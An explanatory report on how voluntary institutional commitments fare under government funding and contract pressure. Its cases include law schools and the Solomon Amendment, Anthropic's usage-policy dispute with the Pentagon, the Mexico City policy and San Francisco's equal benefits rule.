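# Whether voluntary institutional commitments hold under government funding or contract pressure

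## What is a voluntary commitment, and how can government money put it under pressure?

Organisations often adopt rules that no law requires, and governments that fund or buy from these organisations sometimes want them to drop the rules. Two American disputes, about thirty years apart, illustrate this.

In the 1990s, law schools barred employers that discriminated from their recruiting programmes. The placement office of the University of Pennsylvania's law school admitted only recruiters who signed a statement that they did not discriminate, which the military could not sign (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1997). Under "don't ask, don't tell", the armed forces could discharge anyone who said they were gay. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, which put a university's federal money at risk if its law school shut out military recruiters.

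The other dispute concerns Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic sells Claude under a usage policy, which states what an AI developer's models may not be used for. The version that applied to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up the two limits.

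In both the placement office dispute and the language model dispute, the organisation had written the rule itself and could withdraw it without asking a legislature or a court. The government could therefore get rid of the rule without repealing anything, by making it expensive enough that the organisation would withdraw it.

### Commitments, duties and promises

A voluntary commitment is a policy that an organisation adopts and announces without being legally required to, and that it can change by its own decision. From outside it can look much like a legal duty or a contractual promise, but the three differ in who can enforce them. A legal duty comes from a statute or regulation. A regulator, a prosecutor or sometimes an injured person can enforce it, and the organisation cannot cancel it. A contractual promise binds the parties who signed it. If one breaches it, the other can sue, and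 neither can change the terms alone.

No outside authority can enforce a voluntary commitment, though students can protest, employees can resign, and customers can go elsewhere. Consumer-protection law may apply to a company that advertises one policy and follows another, but the offence is the false statement, and the company can still withdraw the policy openly.

The law schools' nondiscrimination rules were voluntary in the sense used above, but they did have a private outside enforcer, the Association of American Law Schools (AALS). Its bylaws required member schools to include sexual orientation in their rules and to open their facilities only to employers whose practices were consistent with the association's own statement. According to *Solomon Amendment Information*, a guide from NALP, the association of legal career professionals, AALS policy at that time required members to ban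 military recruiting unless they qualified for a narrow exception, such as the one for some religious schools. A school that repealed its rule would have broken no law, but it would have put its standing in the AALS in doubt.

Anthropic's policy became a contractual obligation for a customer once the customer agreed to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described the policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it there and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. It had a right to object to a breach if it learned of one, and it could release the Pentagon from the restriction at any time. The Pentagon was asking for that release, which put pressure on the part that was still voluntary, Anthropic's decision to keep insisting on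 the restriction.

### Four kinds of pressure

Government money reaches organisations through grants and purchases. A funding condition makes a grant or subsidy depend on what the recipient does or doesn't do. Contract leverage is pressure applied by awarding, denying or cancelling purchase contracts, or by setting their terms. Either can stay close to the activity the government is paying for or extend well beyond it, so there are four kinds of pressure.

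The mildest form of pressure is a condition that applies only to the funded activity. The recipient follows the government's rule inside the programme, keeps its own rule everywhere else, and can escape the condition by giving up one grant. In practice, it is easy to dispute where the funded activity ends. American grants for fighting AIDS required recipients to adopt a statement renouncing prostitution. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued on behalf of the groups that objected. It said they preferred not to speak about prostitution at all, and did not want to advocate it, because their work often depends on people at the margins of society. Although the required statement concerned the same subject as the grants, a statement of policy commits the whole organisation, including the parts that the grant does not pay for.

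A condition can also put unrelated funds at risk. Under the Solomon Amendment, if any part of a university denied military recruiters equal access, the entire university would lose certain federal funds, according to Oxford University Press's introduction to the Supreme Court's ruling on the law. Hamilton (2006), in a column that welcomed the ruling, wrote that all federal funding except student financial aid was at risk. For Harvard, that included about $500 million a year in research funding, according to Harvard Magazine's *Military Recruiting Upheld* (2006). A law faculty's rule about job interviews could therefore take money from laboratory researchers who had no part in the rule and may not care about it. The university's president has to answer to those researchers as well as to the law faculty.

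When the government is buying, the narrow form of pressure is a required contract term. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract to buy AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. A developer that signs can keep the policy on its website and in force for other customers, but agrees that it does not apply to the government. Refusing means losing the sale, which for Anthropic was a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

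The government's position is strongest when it acts as a buyer setting terms. Buyers do this all the time, and even the judge who ruled for Anthropic wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government in court, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or condition a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Someone who shares Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons can still find the point about accountability fair, because the company's limits were a private firm's judgement about what the military should do with a tool, and voters had no say in them.

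The widest form of pressure is an exclusion that also applies to the organisation's other customers. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Such an order makes the government's suppliers enforce the exclusion, because each must choose between the Pentagon and the excluded firm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to the company in fear or confusion. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. This is a litigant's own estimate, but the 2026 figure is at least ten times the full value of the disputed contract.

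The court struck that ban down in August 2026. A narrower measure, a supply chain risk designation, survived a separate challenge in September. This formal finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and from contractors' work on them. It therefore affects contractors as well as the supplier. The Pentagon had already asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

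American law limits such pressure. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not require a recipient to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even where, as Sullivan notes in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty*, it had no obligation to offer the benefit. The doctrine helps an organisation only if its policy counts as the exercise of such a right, and the law review article *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Constitutional Text* finds no coherent account in the case law of when a condition goes too far.

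### What can happen to the policy

An organisation under pressure has options besides standing firm or giving in. Looking at its written policy separately from its actions helps to distinguish them.

| Outcome | Written policy | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | Unchanged | Unchanged, and the organisation loses money or business |
| Kept with symbolic compliance | Unchanged, or altered only for show | No longer matches the text |
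| Narrowed | Forbids less than before | Follows the new text |
| Suspended | Unchanged | The organisation openly stops applying the policy in one case or for a time |
| Repealed | Gone | The organisation does what the policy used to forbid, or is free to |
| Dropped in advance | Gone or weaker before anyone makes a threat | Follows the new text, or the lack of one |

One dispute can produce several of these outcomes at once. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work already had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. During the negotiations, the company narrowed the policy further by agreeing to eliminate most of the remaining restrictions, but it refused to give up two, at a cost. Assessing each restriction separately is more tedious than asking whether the policy as a whole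 survived, but it is more accurate.

Yale Law School is the clearest example of suspension. In the autumn of 2002, facing a Defense Department deadline, Yale let military recruiters into its official interview programme. The Harvard Crimson (2002) reported that the university said at the time that it believed its policy was lawful and would seek an authoritative ruling. The Advocate (2002) described the change as a temporary suspension that the Pentagon had forced on the school. The policy continued to apply to every other employer.

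Schools made exceptions of this sort because doing so preserved more of the rule than abolishing it for all employers, and a school that wanted to keep its funds had to do one or the other. The Supreme Court later held that treating the army like any other employer that discriminated was not enough, and that military recruiters had to get the same access as employers in good standing. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds law school access for military recruiters* (2006) reproduces the passage.

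Suspension and symbolic compliance can be hard to tell apart. After the schools let military recruiters in, their nondiscrimination rules remained in print while an employer that would not hire gay students interviewed on campus. One difference is openness. A school has suspended its rule if it tells students that it is making an exception and why, but it is complying only on paper if it keeps quoting the rule as if nothing had happened. It also matters how the school makes up for the exception. NALP's *Amelioration Best Practices Guide* (2007) describes duties that schools took on in return for admitting the military, and advises staff to ask gay students at least once a year what support they would like. It is debatable whether an annual conversation amounts to much. Symbolic compliance was a risk even before the Pentagon became involved. *AALS as Creative Problem Solver* (Cox, 2006) describes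 the association's problems in making its own bylaw more than a requirement "in name only".

It can also be hard to tell whether an institution has narrowed a commitment. Before the 2002 deadline, Yale already let the military hold information sessions on campus and gave recruiters students' names and contact details. It required employers to sign its statement only if they wanted to join the interview programme. Yale may have narrowed its rule to comply with the law, or the rule may only ever have covered interviews. It is impossible to tell which without the earlier wording and its date.

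### The cases that nobody sees

An organisation that drops its policy before anyone threatens it leaves almost no evidence, because there is no official letter, missed deadline or lawsuit. It has little reason to announce that it gave way to pressure it only anticipated, and the change looks like routine editing to anyone who notices it. By contrast, much of what is known about Anthropic's negotiations comes from emails and declarations in a court record, which exists because the company refused and then went to court.

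The closest thing to an observed case of advance compliance comes from the same record. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that "have never raised" such concerns. If he was right, those vendors may never have had comparable limits, may have dropped them for their own reasons, or may have seen what the Pentagon wanted and dropped them before the issue came up. Hegseth was also bargaining, which gave him a reason to mention other vendors. His remark is a reason to look for advance compliance, but it doesn't show how common it is.

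Companies presumably had more incentive to comply early after the government acted against Anthropic. Trade associations of government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. A company with that fear can protect itself by deleting a sentence in its usage policy that the Pentagon might dislike.

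Public cases are a biased sample because they tend to miss institutions that drop a commitment quietly. Suppose a hundred suppliers have the same rule. Eighty quietly drop it after reading the terms of a tender. Twenty publicly refuse to drop it, and twelve of those still have the rule a year later. Someone relying on news reports and court files would see only the twenty and calculate a survival rate of 60 percent, when the true rate is 12 percent.

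The record can also leave out commitments that held. Sometimes an official reads a policy, decides that it is not worth a quarrel and buys the product anyway. So the known cases are good evidence of how pressure works and of what organisations do once a dispute is public, but poor evidence of how often commitments last.

Better evidence would require a dated record of which institutions had which rules. Something like this once existed for law schools. *The AALS Sexual Orientation Policy* (McDowell, 1992), an article that argued against barring military recruiters, cited an unofficial Air Force index of the schools its recruiters could and could not visit, and noted that university policies on the matter changed regularly. With several dated copies of such an index, a researcher could count the schools that began admitting recruiters before any threat to their funds. Governments' contracts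 with AI developers are mostly confidential, so outsiders have to rely on archived copies of published usage policies. These can establish when a restriction was removed, but the reason usually has to come from someone involved in the decision.

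## What did American law schools do when their nondiscrimination rules put federal funds at risk?

Almost every law school that had to choose between its nondiscrimination rule and federal money kept the money and let the military recruit. The schools suspended the rule for the military but still applied it to all other employers. This is the closest case to a natural experiment on voluntary commitments under financial pressure, because more than 160 schools had nearly the same rule and the same funder, and the penalty for keeping the rule grew in steps between 1994 and 2004.

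The effect of the funding threat is hard to isolate. Congress raised the penalty because schools were resisting, and in the decisive years the Pentagon changed both what it asked for and what it threatened.

### The schools' rule and the military's rule

New York University's law school was the first to add sexual orientation to its nondiscrimination policy, in the late 1970s. Yale did so in 1978 and kept the military out of its career office from then on. In 1990 the AALS voted unanimously to require its members to do the same in their policies, and all of them, more than 160 schools, complied. This history comes mostly from two court opinions in the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The opinions rely largely on the schools' account of the facts, which the government did not dispute.

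The ban only withheld the school's help. Students could still contact an employer that the career office had turned away and take a job with it.

The military had formally excluded gay people since the First World War, and in 1993 Congress wrote the exclusion into statute. After that, the Pentagon could not truthfully have signed a law school's nondiscrimination form even if its leaders had wanted to, because only Congress could change the policy.

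### How the penalty grew

Representative Gerald Solomon of New York proposed the first version of his amendment in 1994. He argued that an all-volunteer military depends on recruiting, and that universities were free to dislike the armed forces but should not expect federal money while they interfered with recruiters. The House approved the amendment by 271 votes to 126. The Pentagon opposed it. It feared that cutting universities off would harm defence research, and a 1972 law, which it rarely used, already let it withhold money from universities that barred recruiters.

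| Date | What the law school had to give recruiters | Money at risk if it refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Entry to campus and access to students | The law school's own Pentagon funds |
| 1996, for the 1997 fiscal year | The same | The law school's own funds from the Pentagon and several other departments, including some student aid |
| October 1999 to January 2000 | The same | The whole university's Pentagon funds and the law school's own funds from the other departments, but no student aid |
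| From autumn 2001, by informal policy | Treatment equal to that of other recruiters | All the university's federal funds, as the Pentagon hinted to Yale |
| October 2004 | Equal treatment, now required by statute | Funds of the whole university from the departments listed in the law, but no student aid |

Accounts of the law often give conflicting dates, partly because Congress passed overlapping provisions. According to the United States Code's *Miscellaneous Prohibitions and Penalties* (2011), the section that now contains the law dates from February 1996, when it dealt with universities that banned military officer-training units. Congress broadened it to cover recruiting in October 1999. Newspapers that date the Solomon Amendment to 1996 are two years late on recruiting, which an overlapping provision had covered since 1994.

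The most important change was the extension of the penalty from the law school to the university. Congress amended the law on 5 October 1999 to cover an institution "including any subelement", and the Pentagon issued a matching rule on 13 January 2000. Sources disagree about how far this went. NALP describes the university's federal funding in general as being at risk from then on. The appeals court that heard the law schools' case read the Pentagon's regulations as putting only Pentagon money at risk for the university, while money from other departments was at risk only for the law school itself. The court cited the regulation's text, so its reading is probably more accurate. After 2001, Pentagon officials threatened all of a university's federal funds, which the court noted went beyond their own regulations.

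Student aid was at risk for only about three years. The 1996 version of the Solomon Amendment covered aid programmes that schools applied for, such as Perkins loans and work-study jobs, but not grants and loans that went directly to students. In October 1999 the Frank-Campbell Amendment exempted all student aid.

The changes of 1999 and 2000 shifted most of the financial risk from the law school's budget and its students' loans to scientists elsewhere in the university.

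### Compromises that the Pentagon accepted and then rejected

Schools did not generally abandon their nondiscrimination rules at first under the larger penalty, because complying with the law was still fairly easy. The law penalized only schools that prohibited or effectively prevented military recruiting on campus, so a school could let military recruiters in and still refuse them the help it gave other recruiters.

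Many schools gave military recruiters some access but limited the help they provided. Harvard let recruiters work through the law school's veterans' association but did not let its placement staff arrange interviews. Boston College allowed interviews on campus but kept the military's brochures in the library, away from the career office. The University of Southern California posted notices in its student newsletter and sent recruiters to the campus officer-training unit to book rooms. Until the autumn of 2001, the Pentagon treated such arrangements as lawful and expressed enthusiasm for the schools' cooperation. The Harvard Crimson reported that earlier military reviews had found Harvard's policy compliant.

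After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon began to demand that schools treat military recruiters as well as other employers' recruiters. It took the wording from an exemption in its own regulations, which protected a school from penalties, whatever its policy said, if it gave the military access "at least equal in quality and scope" to that of other employers. Meeting that standard had been one of several ways to comply. The Pentagon now treated any school that fell short of it as a violator, although Congress had not changed the statute.

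In 2002 the Pentagon told the University of Southern California that its existing arrangement for military recruiters was no longer enough, and that the career office also had to invite the military to an off-campus job fair. The Pentagon argued that anything less than equal treatment suggests to students that military service is "less honorable or desirable" than other work. This is a serious argument, because the schools did intend to send a message about the military's hiring policy, and a student might well have taken it as a judgement on the military itself. But the same officials had accepted separate arrangements a year or two earlier, so a school that had negotiated one in good faith had no lasting protection.

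### The turn of 2002

Over roughly a year, the Pentagon warned some 15 law schools that their universities would lose all federal research money unless the schools allowed official military recruiting visits. Harvard and Stanford both gave in. Harvard administrators first tried to change the Pentagon's position in meetings with senior civilian and military officials. They concluded that the department would not back down soon, and announced on 23 August 2002 that the military could take part in official recruiting.

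Yale held out a few weeks longer. *Burt v. Rumsfeld* (2005), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in a suit by members of the law faculty, describes what happened. An army colonel wrote to Yale's president in December 2001 to ask about the school's policy. In May 2002 he set a deadline of 1 July for changes, after which he might recommend cutting off funds. The law faculty voted that autumn for a "temporary" suspension of the policy. The Harvard Crimson put the money at stake at roughly $350 million, and the court put it at $300 million.

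Yale suspended its nondiscrimination rule involuntarily, because of the threat to its federal funds. The government's lawyer eventually conceded this after the judge repeatedly asked him what evidence might show that the faculty had acted freely. Without such a concession, it is often hard to prove that pressure caused an organisation to change its policy, because the organisation can claim other reasons.

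The appeals court wrote that by the 2003 recruiting season, every law school that received federal funds had suspended its nondiscrimination rule for military recruiters. *Protecting the Right to Protest Discrimination* (Colb, 2003), a column by a law professor who supported the schools, attributed the same claim to the complaint in their lawsuit. The Connecticut court wrote more cautiously that every law school belonging to a university with federal funding appeared to have given way, so some independent law schools may not have.

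Fear of the penalty also affected which schools protested openly. The Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (FAIR), an association of law schools and faculties, sued the government in September 2003 but kept most of its membership secret. When the government questioned its right to sue, Golden Gate University's law school and the faculty of Whittier Law School let FAIR name them, and New York University's law school and the faculty of Chicago-Kent soon followed. Harvard never joined the suit, according to Harvard Magazine, but in September 2005 it joined Yale, Columbia, Cornell and three other universities in a brief supporting the schools, as The Cornell Daily Sun reported. By then the case had reached the Supreme Court, and filing a brief carried less risk than refusing to admit recruiters.

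The Pentagon continued to threaten Yale's funding after the university suspended its rule. In May 2003 a Pentagon official told Yale that the policy "remains an obstacle" to recruiters and that he would recommend cutting off Pentagon funds unless it changed. Yale replied, the Pentagon asked for more information, and in December 2004 the government's lawyer told the court that the department had still not made a final decision. Yale had suspended its rule to avoid a penalty that the government never formally imposed. A university that depends on research grants could hardly wait to find out whether the government would carry out its threat.

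The military gained little at Yale. One student interviewed with its recruiters in autumn 2002, none did the following spring, and five more did in the next academic year. The Yale Daily News also counted six in all and reported that none accepted a military job. One student got an army internship in 2003, but outside the official interview programmes. Yale's graduates have unusually attractive alternatives, so recruiting may have gone better elsewhere. The Pentagon could also argue that it cared about its standing on campus as well as the number of recruits, and that exempting one famous school would have made it difficult to insist on access at the others.

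### Three schools that refused

Law schools had kept the military out because it would not sign their nondiscrimination statement. In September 2005, The Advocate's *Department of Defense pulls funding for gay-friendly law schools* reported that the Pentagon was withholding funds from New York Law School, Vermont Law School and William Mitchell College of Law in Minnesota. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the three had not supplied a written policy stating that they did not deny the military access to campus.

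All three law schools were independent of any research university. (New York Law School is separate from New York University.) Law schools seldom receive much federal money, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut pointed out, and by 2005 their students' aid was exempt. The Advocate's report gives no amounts, but the three schools could lose only their own grants and contracts. At Yale, by contrast, nearly all of the $300 million or more at risk went to people outside the law school.

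The explanation also fits the late 1990s. While student aid was still at risk, an independent law school had almost as much reason to yield as one inside a university. The AALS wrote at the time that "most law schools" had to choose between aid critical to their students and an environment that protected those students from discrimination. Once Congress exempted the aid, schools with no parent university could again afford to refuse.

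Independence made refusal possible, but other independent law schools, such as Brooklyn Law School, were not among the three that refused. Some other factor, perhaps the views of the faculty or the dean, must have separated the refusers from schools in the same financial position, but three cases are too few to identify it. Accounts from 2011 name only Vermont and William Mitchell as holdouts, so New York Law School had presumably let the recruiters back in by then.

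Law schools could also have kept both their nondiscrimination rules and their federal funds by barring all employers from recruiting on campus, because the Pentagon's regulations exempted schools that did so. That would have treated everyone equally, but it would have hurt the students whom the career office was meant to serve. No law school seems to have done this.

### When the courts ruled for the schools

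For a little over a year, some schools had a chance to bar military recruiters again. On 29 November 2004, a federal appeals court found that FAIR was likely to win its case and was entitled to a preliminary injunction. On 31 January 2005, the judge in Connecticut ruled for the Yale faculty. The Advocate (2005) reported that Yale's law school could turn recruiters away for the first time in two years. According to NALP, Yale announced that it would do so that spring.

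The speed of the announcement suggests that the faculty had meant the word "temporary". It also shows a practical advantage of suspending a rule over repealing it. Yale still had its rule, so the school only had to stop making an exception. After a repeal, the faculty would have had to write and pass a new rule, possibly with different members and against the advice of the university's lawyers.

Yale's experience cannot show how much of the difference was due to suspension. The schools that yielded all seem to have suspended their rules, so there are no schools that repealed theirs to compare them with. The schools also had a reason to avoid repeal that had little to do with their convictions, since the AALS still required them to have the rule. Suspension also had a disadvantage, in that the Pentagon continued to press Yale partly because the rule still existed. Repeal would have given officials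 less to object to.

The reversal did not last. In March 2006 the Supreme Court upheld the Solomon Amendment 8–0 because it regulated schools' conduct rather than their speech. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2007) applied that decision to Yale's case and ruled against the faculty. The "temporary" suspension of 2002 was likely to continue unless Congress changed either the funding law or the military's policy.

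The day after the Supreme Court ruling, Harvard Law School's dean, Elena Kagan, wrote that the military's policy was "profoundly wrong" but that the school would continue to help military recruiters. She urged people at the school to make their opposition heard. In May 2007 the Pentagon proposed tightening the standard further, by requiring schools to give military recruiters the same access as whichever civilian recruiter they treated best.

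### Amelioration, and what was left after 2011

The AALS could have disciplined members that broke its by-law under threat of losing federal funds, but then nearly every law school in the country would have been in breach. Instead, it excused schools that admitted the military if they took steps to offset the harm to their students, which it called "amelioration".

The Department of Justice appendix quotes the instructions that the Association of American Law Schools (AALS) gave to law schools. Each year, a school should tell everyone in the law school community that the military discriminates on a basis the school's rules forbid, and that it is on campus only because the school would otherwise lose funds or because the university has ordered the law school to admit it. The school could also hold forums or panels on the military's policy. The AALS required no other particular measure, but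 its executive committee would judge whether a school's efforts as a whole gave students a hospitable environment.

The annual notice is the most valuable part because it keeps a suspension from becoming symbolic compliance. The weakness of amelioration was that it required little effort and its standard was vague. A school could satisfy the association with a poster and a panel discussion, and outsiders had difficulty telling a determined effort from a routine one. By 2006 the protest had become a routine part of recruiting season. At Cornell, the law school's dean said after the Supreme Court ruling that it would not really change what the school did, because the school was already issuing statements that the military was violating its policy.

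Amelioration also weakened the schools' position in court, because the more effectively a school protested, the harder it was to claim that the law had silenced it. The dissenting appeals court judge argued that nobody would mistake the recruiters' presence for the school's approval, since schools could put up signs and billboards against the military's policy and many had already publicised their disagreement.

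The dispute over gay service members ended in 2011 because the government changed its policy. Once the military stopped excluding openly gay people, schools could apply their nondiscrimination rules to every employer again without making an exception for it. Vermont and William Mitchell lifted their bans on military recruiters that year. In this sense the commitment outlasted the pressure, though at most schools the rules had not applied to the military for most of a decade.

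The Solomon Amendment remained in force, and its effect was visible again in 2019. That April, a new federal policy barred some transgender people from military service, which conflicted with the schools' rules in much the same way. The AALS wrote to deans in June that "law schools should again consider amelioration", according to NALP. This time the association suggested protest without first telling schools to exclude military recruiters. In 1990 it had told its members to keep discriminating employers out of their career offices, and it had accepted protest as a substitute only after Congress put the schools' federal funds at risk.

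## When have charities and health organisations refused the money?

Charities and health organisations rarely refuse government money over its terms, but the refusals come from both sides of American politics. Family planning groups gave up American aid rather than stop their abortion work. The Salvation Army, an evangelical church and charity, gave up city contracts rather than offer employees' unmarried partners the same benefits as spouses. In both cases the organisations thought the government's terms conflicted with their purpose or beliefs. Such a conflict doesn't fully explain the refusals, because other organisations with similar beliefs changed their policies or negotiated a way round the terms.

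### The Mexico City policy

The best figures on refusal come from the Mexico City policy, which the Reagan administration announced at a conference there in 1984. Foreign groups that take American aid must agree not to perform abortions as a method of family planning or actively promote them, even with money from other donors. Later administrations have repeatedly cancelled and restored it. The policy used to cover only family planning aid (about $560 million in the 2018 fiscal year). In 2017 the first Trump administration extended it to almost all global health aid, so groups working on HIV or malaria had to accept it too.

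The State Department says the policy does not reduce total aid, because when one group declines funding, agencies can give it to another that accepts. On this view, the government is only choosing its partners, and patients need not lose anything.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted refusals between May 2017 and September 2018. Its report *Global Health Assistance* (2020) found that organisations declined seven prime awards, which come directly from an American agency, and 47 sub-awards, which the recipient of a prime award passes on to others. The report does not give the total number of sub-awards, but its other figures allow several estimates of the refusal rate.

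| Measure | Declined | Subject to the policy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prime awards | 7 | 1,309 | 0.5% |
| Prime awards already running in May 2017 | 7 | 761 | 0.9% |
| Money still to come, prime awards only | $102 million | $12.3 billion | 0.8% |
| Money still to come, including sub-awards | $153 million | $12.3 billion | 1.2% |

The second row is fairer than the first, because GAO looked for refusals only among awards that were already running when the policy took effect. Groups that objected to the terms probably did not apply for new awards, and the count leaves them out. The rates by money are somewhat too high, because the $12.3 billion excludes money that groups had already accepted after May 2017. USAID made about half of the affected grants by value, and its *PLGHA 2019 Review* found almost the same result, with eight refusals among 1,340 prime awardees.

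A refusal rate of about 1% does not mean that 99% of groups abandoned a commitment. Two-thirds of the money was for HIV/AIDS, and many of the groups that received it presumably did no abortion work and had nothing to give up. The 1,309 awards also probably include many to American organisations, which had to impose the restriction on their foreign partners but did not have to accept it for themselves. A more useful figure would be the share of groups doing abortion work in 2017 that gave it up to keep their funding, but a count of awards cannot show this.

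Two British-based organisations, Marie Stopes International and the International Planned Parenthood Federation, declined the largest awards, of which about $79 million had not yet been paid. Both said that their care included abortion services or referrals and that their patients had a right to them. Organisations that declined smaller awards included one that worked to prevent HIV among girls and young women in Zimbabwe and another that ran HIV services in Ethiopia, some of them for sex workers.

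Affiliates of the two British organisations also declined 26 of the 47 sub-awards. An affiliate of Marie Stopes in Senegal gave up $9.7 million, some of which would have paid for mobile family planning clinics in rural areas. According to Marie Stopes, abortion is illegal in Senegal and the sub-awards did not involve it. The local clinics did not offer abortions, but the affiliate refused because it belonged to Marie Stopes, and patients lost services as a result.

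Neither parent organisation managed to replace the American money. Representatives of both told GAO that contributions from other donors fell far short and that they had to cut family planning services. The government's review found that three of the eight refusals by prime awardees disrupted health care, as did 12 of those by sub-awardees, according to Catholic News Agency (2020). Supporters of the policy took this as evidence that it was working as intended. PAI's *It Is What It Is*, a response to the review, objects that a woman who loses her contraceptive supply may have an unintended pregnancy before a replacement arrives. By these figures, the government usually found a substitute without a gap in care, but it failed to do so in roughly a quarter of the cases.

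Some groups that accepted the terms gave up more than they had to, which a count of signatories would not show. GAO's *International Family Planning Assistance* (2022) reports that confusion about the rules, or fear of breaking them, led these groups to stop providing services that the policy allowed.

President Trump restored the policy in January 2025, and a year later the State Department issued three much broader rules. They took effect on 26 February 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Mexico City Policy*. One deals with abortion. The other two restrict what the government calls "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology", according to Arnold & Porter's *State Department Issues Final Mexico City Policy* (2026). Think Global Health's *Expanding the Mexico City Policy Undermines Global Health*, which opposes the rules, says they cover all non-military foreign aid,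 or about $30 billion a year. C-Fam's *Trump Ends All Foreign Abortion Gender Spending*, which supports them, gives the same figure and says the rules end earlier exemptions for humanitarian programmes, American organisations, foreign governments and international bodies.

The refusal rate from 2017 and 2018 is therefore a poor guide to how many charities will refuse under the new rules. Few health charities perform abortions, but many more probably have a diversity policy or serve transgender patients, so signing would now require more of them to give something up. Refusing is also riskier, because the new rules put their other American aid at risk as well.

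### Brazil and the pledge against prostitution

A 2003 American law required AIDS grantees to oppose prostitution. In 2005 Brazil turned down $40 million rather than condemn prostitution, becoming the first country to take a public stand against the American AIDS programme, according to Salon's *Brazil won't be bullied* (2005). The money was most of a $48 million grant due to run until 2008, Globalnyt's *Brasilien afviser amerikansk aids-bistand, fordi Bush-regeringen kræver fordømmelse af prostitution* reported.

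Brazil's AIDS programme worked closely with sex workers, and officials feared that condemning prostitution would drive them away. According to The Nation's *Just Say Não*, Pedro Chequer, the programme's director, persuaded the American aid agency to remove the agreement's emphasis on sexual abstinence, but the requirement to condemn prostitution was a "deal breaker". Brazil could accept conditions on American money as long as they did not interfere with how its programme reached people.

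Brazil could also afford to refuse because it paid for most of the programme itself. A charity that relies on American grants to pay its staff is in a much weaker position, so Brazil's decision is little evidence of what charities did. Some charities fought the pledge in court, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck it down for American groups. But an organisation can sign a pledge while suing over it, so the litigation does not show how many gave up money.

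### San Francisco's equal benefits rule

In San Francisco the pressure came from the left. From June 1997, the city required its contractors to give employees' domestic partners the same benefits as spouses. Most couples registered with the city as domestic partners were gay and could not then marry. The rule covered a contractor's employees throughout the United States, including those who did no work for the city.

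San Francisco paid Catholic Charities about $5.6 million a year, 40% of the organisation's local budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Archbishop Challenges S.F. Domestic Partners Law* (1997). Archbishop William Levada asked for an exemption from the law and suggested that he might sue. The mayor's spokesman said there would be no exemptions. Soon afterwards, the two sides agreed on different wording. An employer would comply if it let each employee name one "legally domiciled member" of the household to receive the same benefits as a spouse. That person could be a partner, a sibling or an elderly parent, and the employer did not have to ask which.

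The compromise gave gay employees access to the benefits without requiring the church to recognise their relationships. Levada defended it in First Things' *The San Francisco Solution* against two critics. A Catholic had accused him of silently funding domestic partnerships, and a gay man had complained that the compromise let opponents avoid recognising couples. Levada wrote that a lawsuit would have been long, costly and uncertain, and would have made enemies of officials he needed to work with. He also warned that the solution would be expensive and did not recommend it to others.

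Catholic Charities gave up its rule that only spouses could receive such benefits, but kept the underlying principle that a domestic partnership is not equivalent to marriage. The city also compromised by no longer requiring employers to acknowledge domestic partners. A compromise like this depends on how the government words its demand. America's *Different Laws Mean Different Outcomes* contrasts this compromise with a later law in Washington, DC, which required Catholic Charities there to recognise same-sex marriage in its own policies. The Washington archdiocese had not had the same trouble with the district's earlier domestic partnership law.

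The Salvation Army could have used the San Francisco compromise, and it was considering household benefits before it broke with the city. Docter described the Army's position at the time in *The Army and Administrative Code 12B*. The services it ran under city contracts cost about $8.2 million a year, of which it paid $4.7 million itself. It asked the city for waivers, arguing that nobody else could provide services of the same quality. It also worried that a change made for San Francisco could affect its personnel policy nationally.

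After 11 months of talks, the Salvation Army announced in June 1998 that it was ending its contracts with San Francisco. It lost $3.5 million and laid off about 60 of its 400 employees in the city, according to *Salvation Army ends contracts with San Francisco* (Herlinger, 1998). It also had to cut back food, shelter and drug treatment programmes. Richard Love, who ran its San Francisco operation, said the Salvation Army could not do anything there that it could not do nationally.

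Love later described how the organisation had recovered. It bought a warehouse to use as a social service centre and opened some meal sites where people paid full price, which helped fund meals for poorer people. By its latest financial year, its total spending in the city had risen to $14.5 million. But although the charity was large and had many private donors, Love acknowledged in *The San Francisco Lesson* that donations had never fully replaced the contract money.

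In November 2001, the Salvation Army's western leaders changed their minds and extended health benefits in 13 states to any adult member of an employee's household, including a gay partner. Love now said that it "really wasn't a gay issue, it was a health care issue", Beliefnet's *Salvation Army Extends Benefits to Domestic Partners* (2001) reported. Less than two weeks later, the national leadership cancelled the change and took back control of health benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salvation Army Rescinds Domestic-Partner Benefits*. The cancellation put an estimated $28 million in government contracts in the western region at risk, Christianity Today reported.

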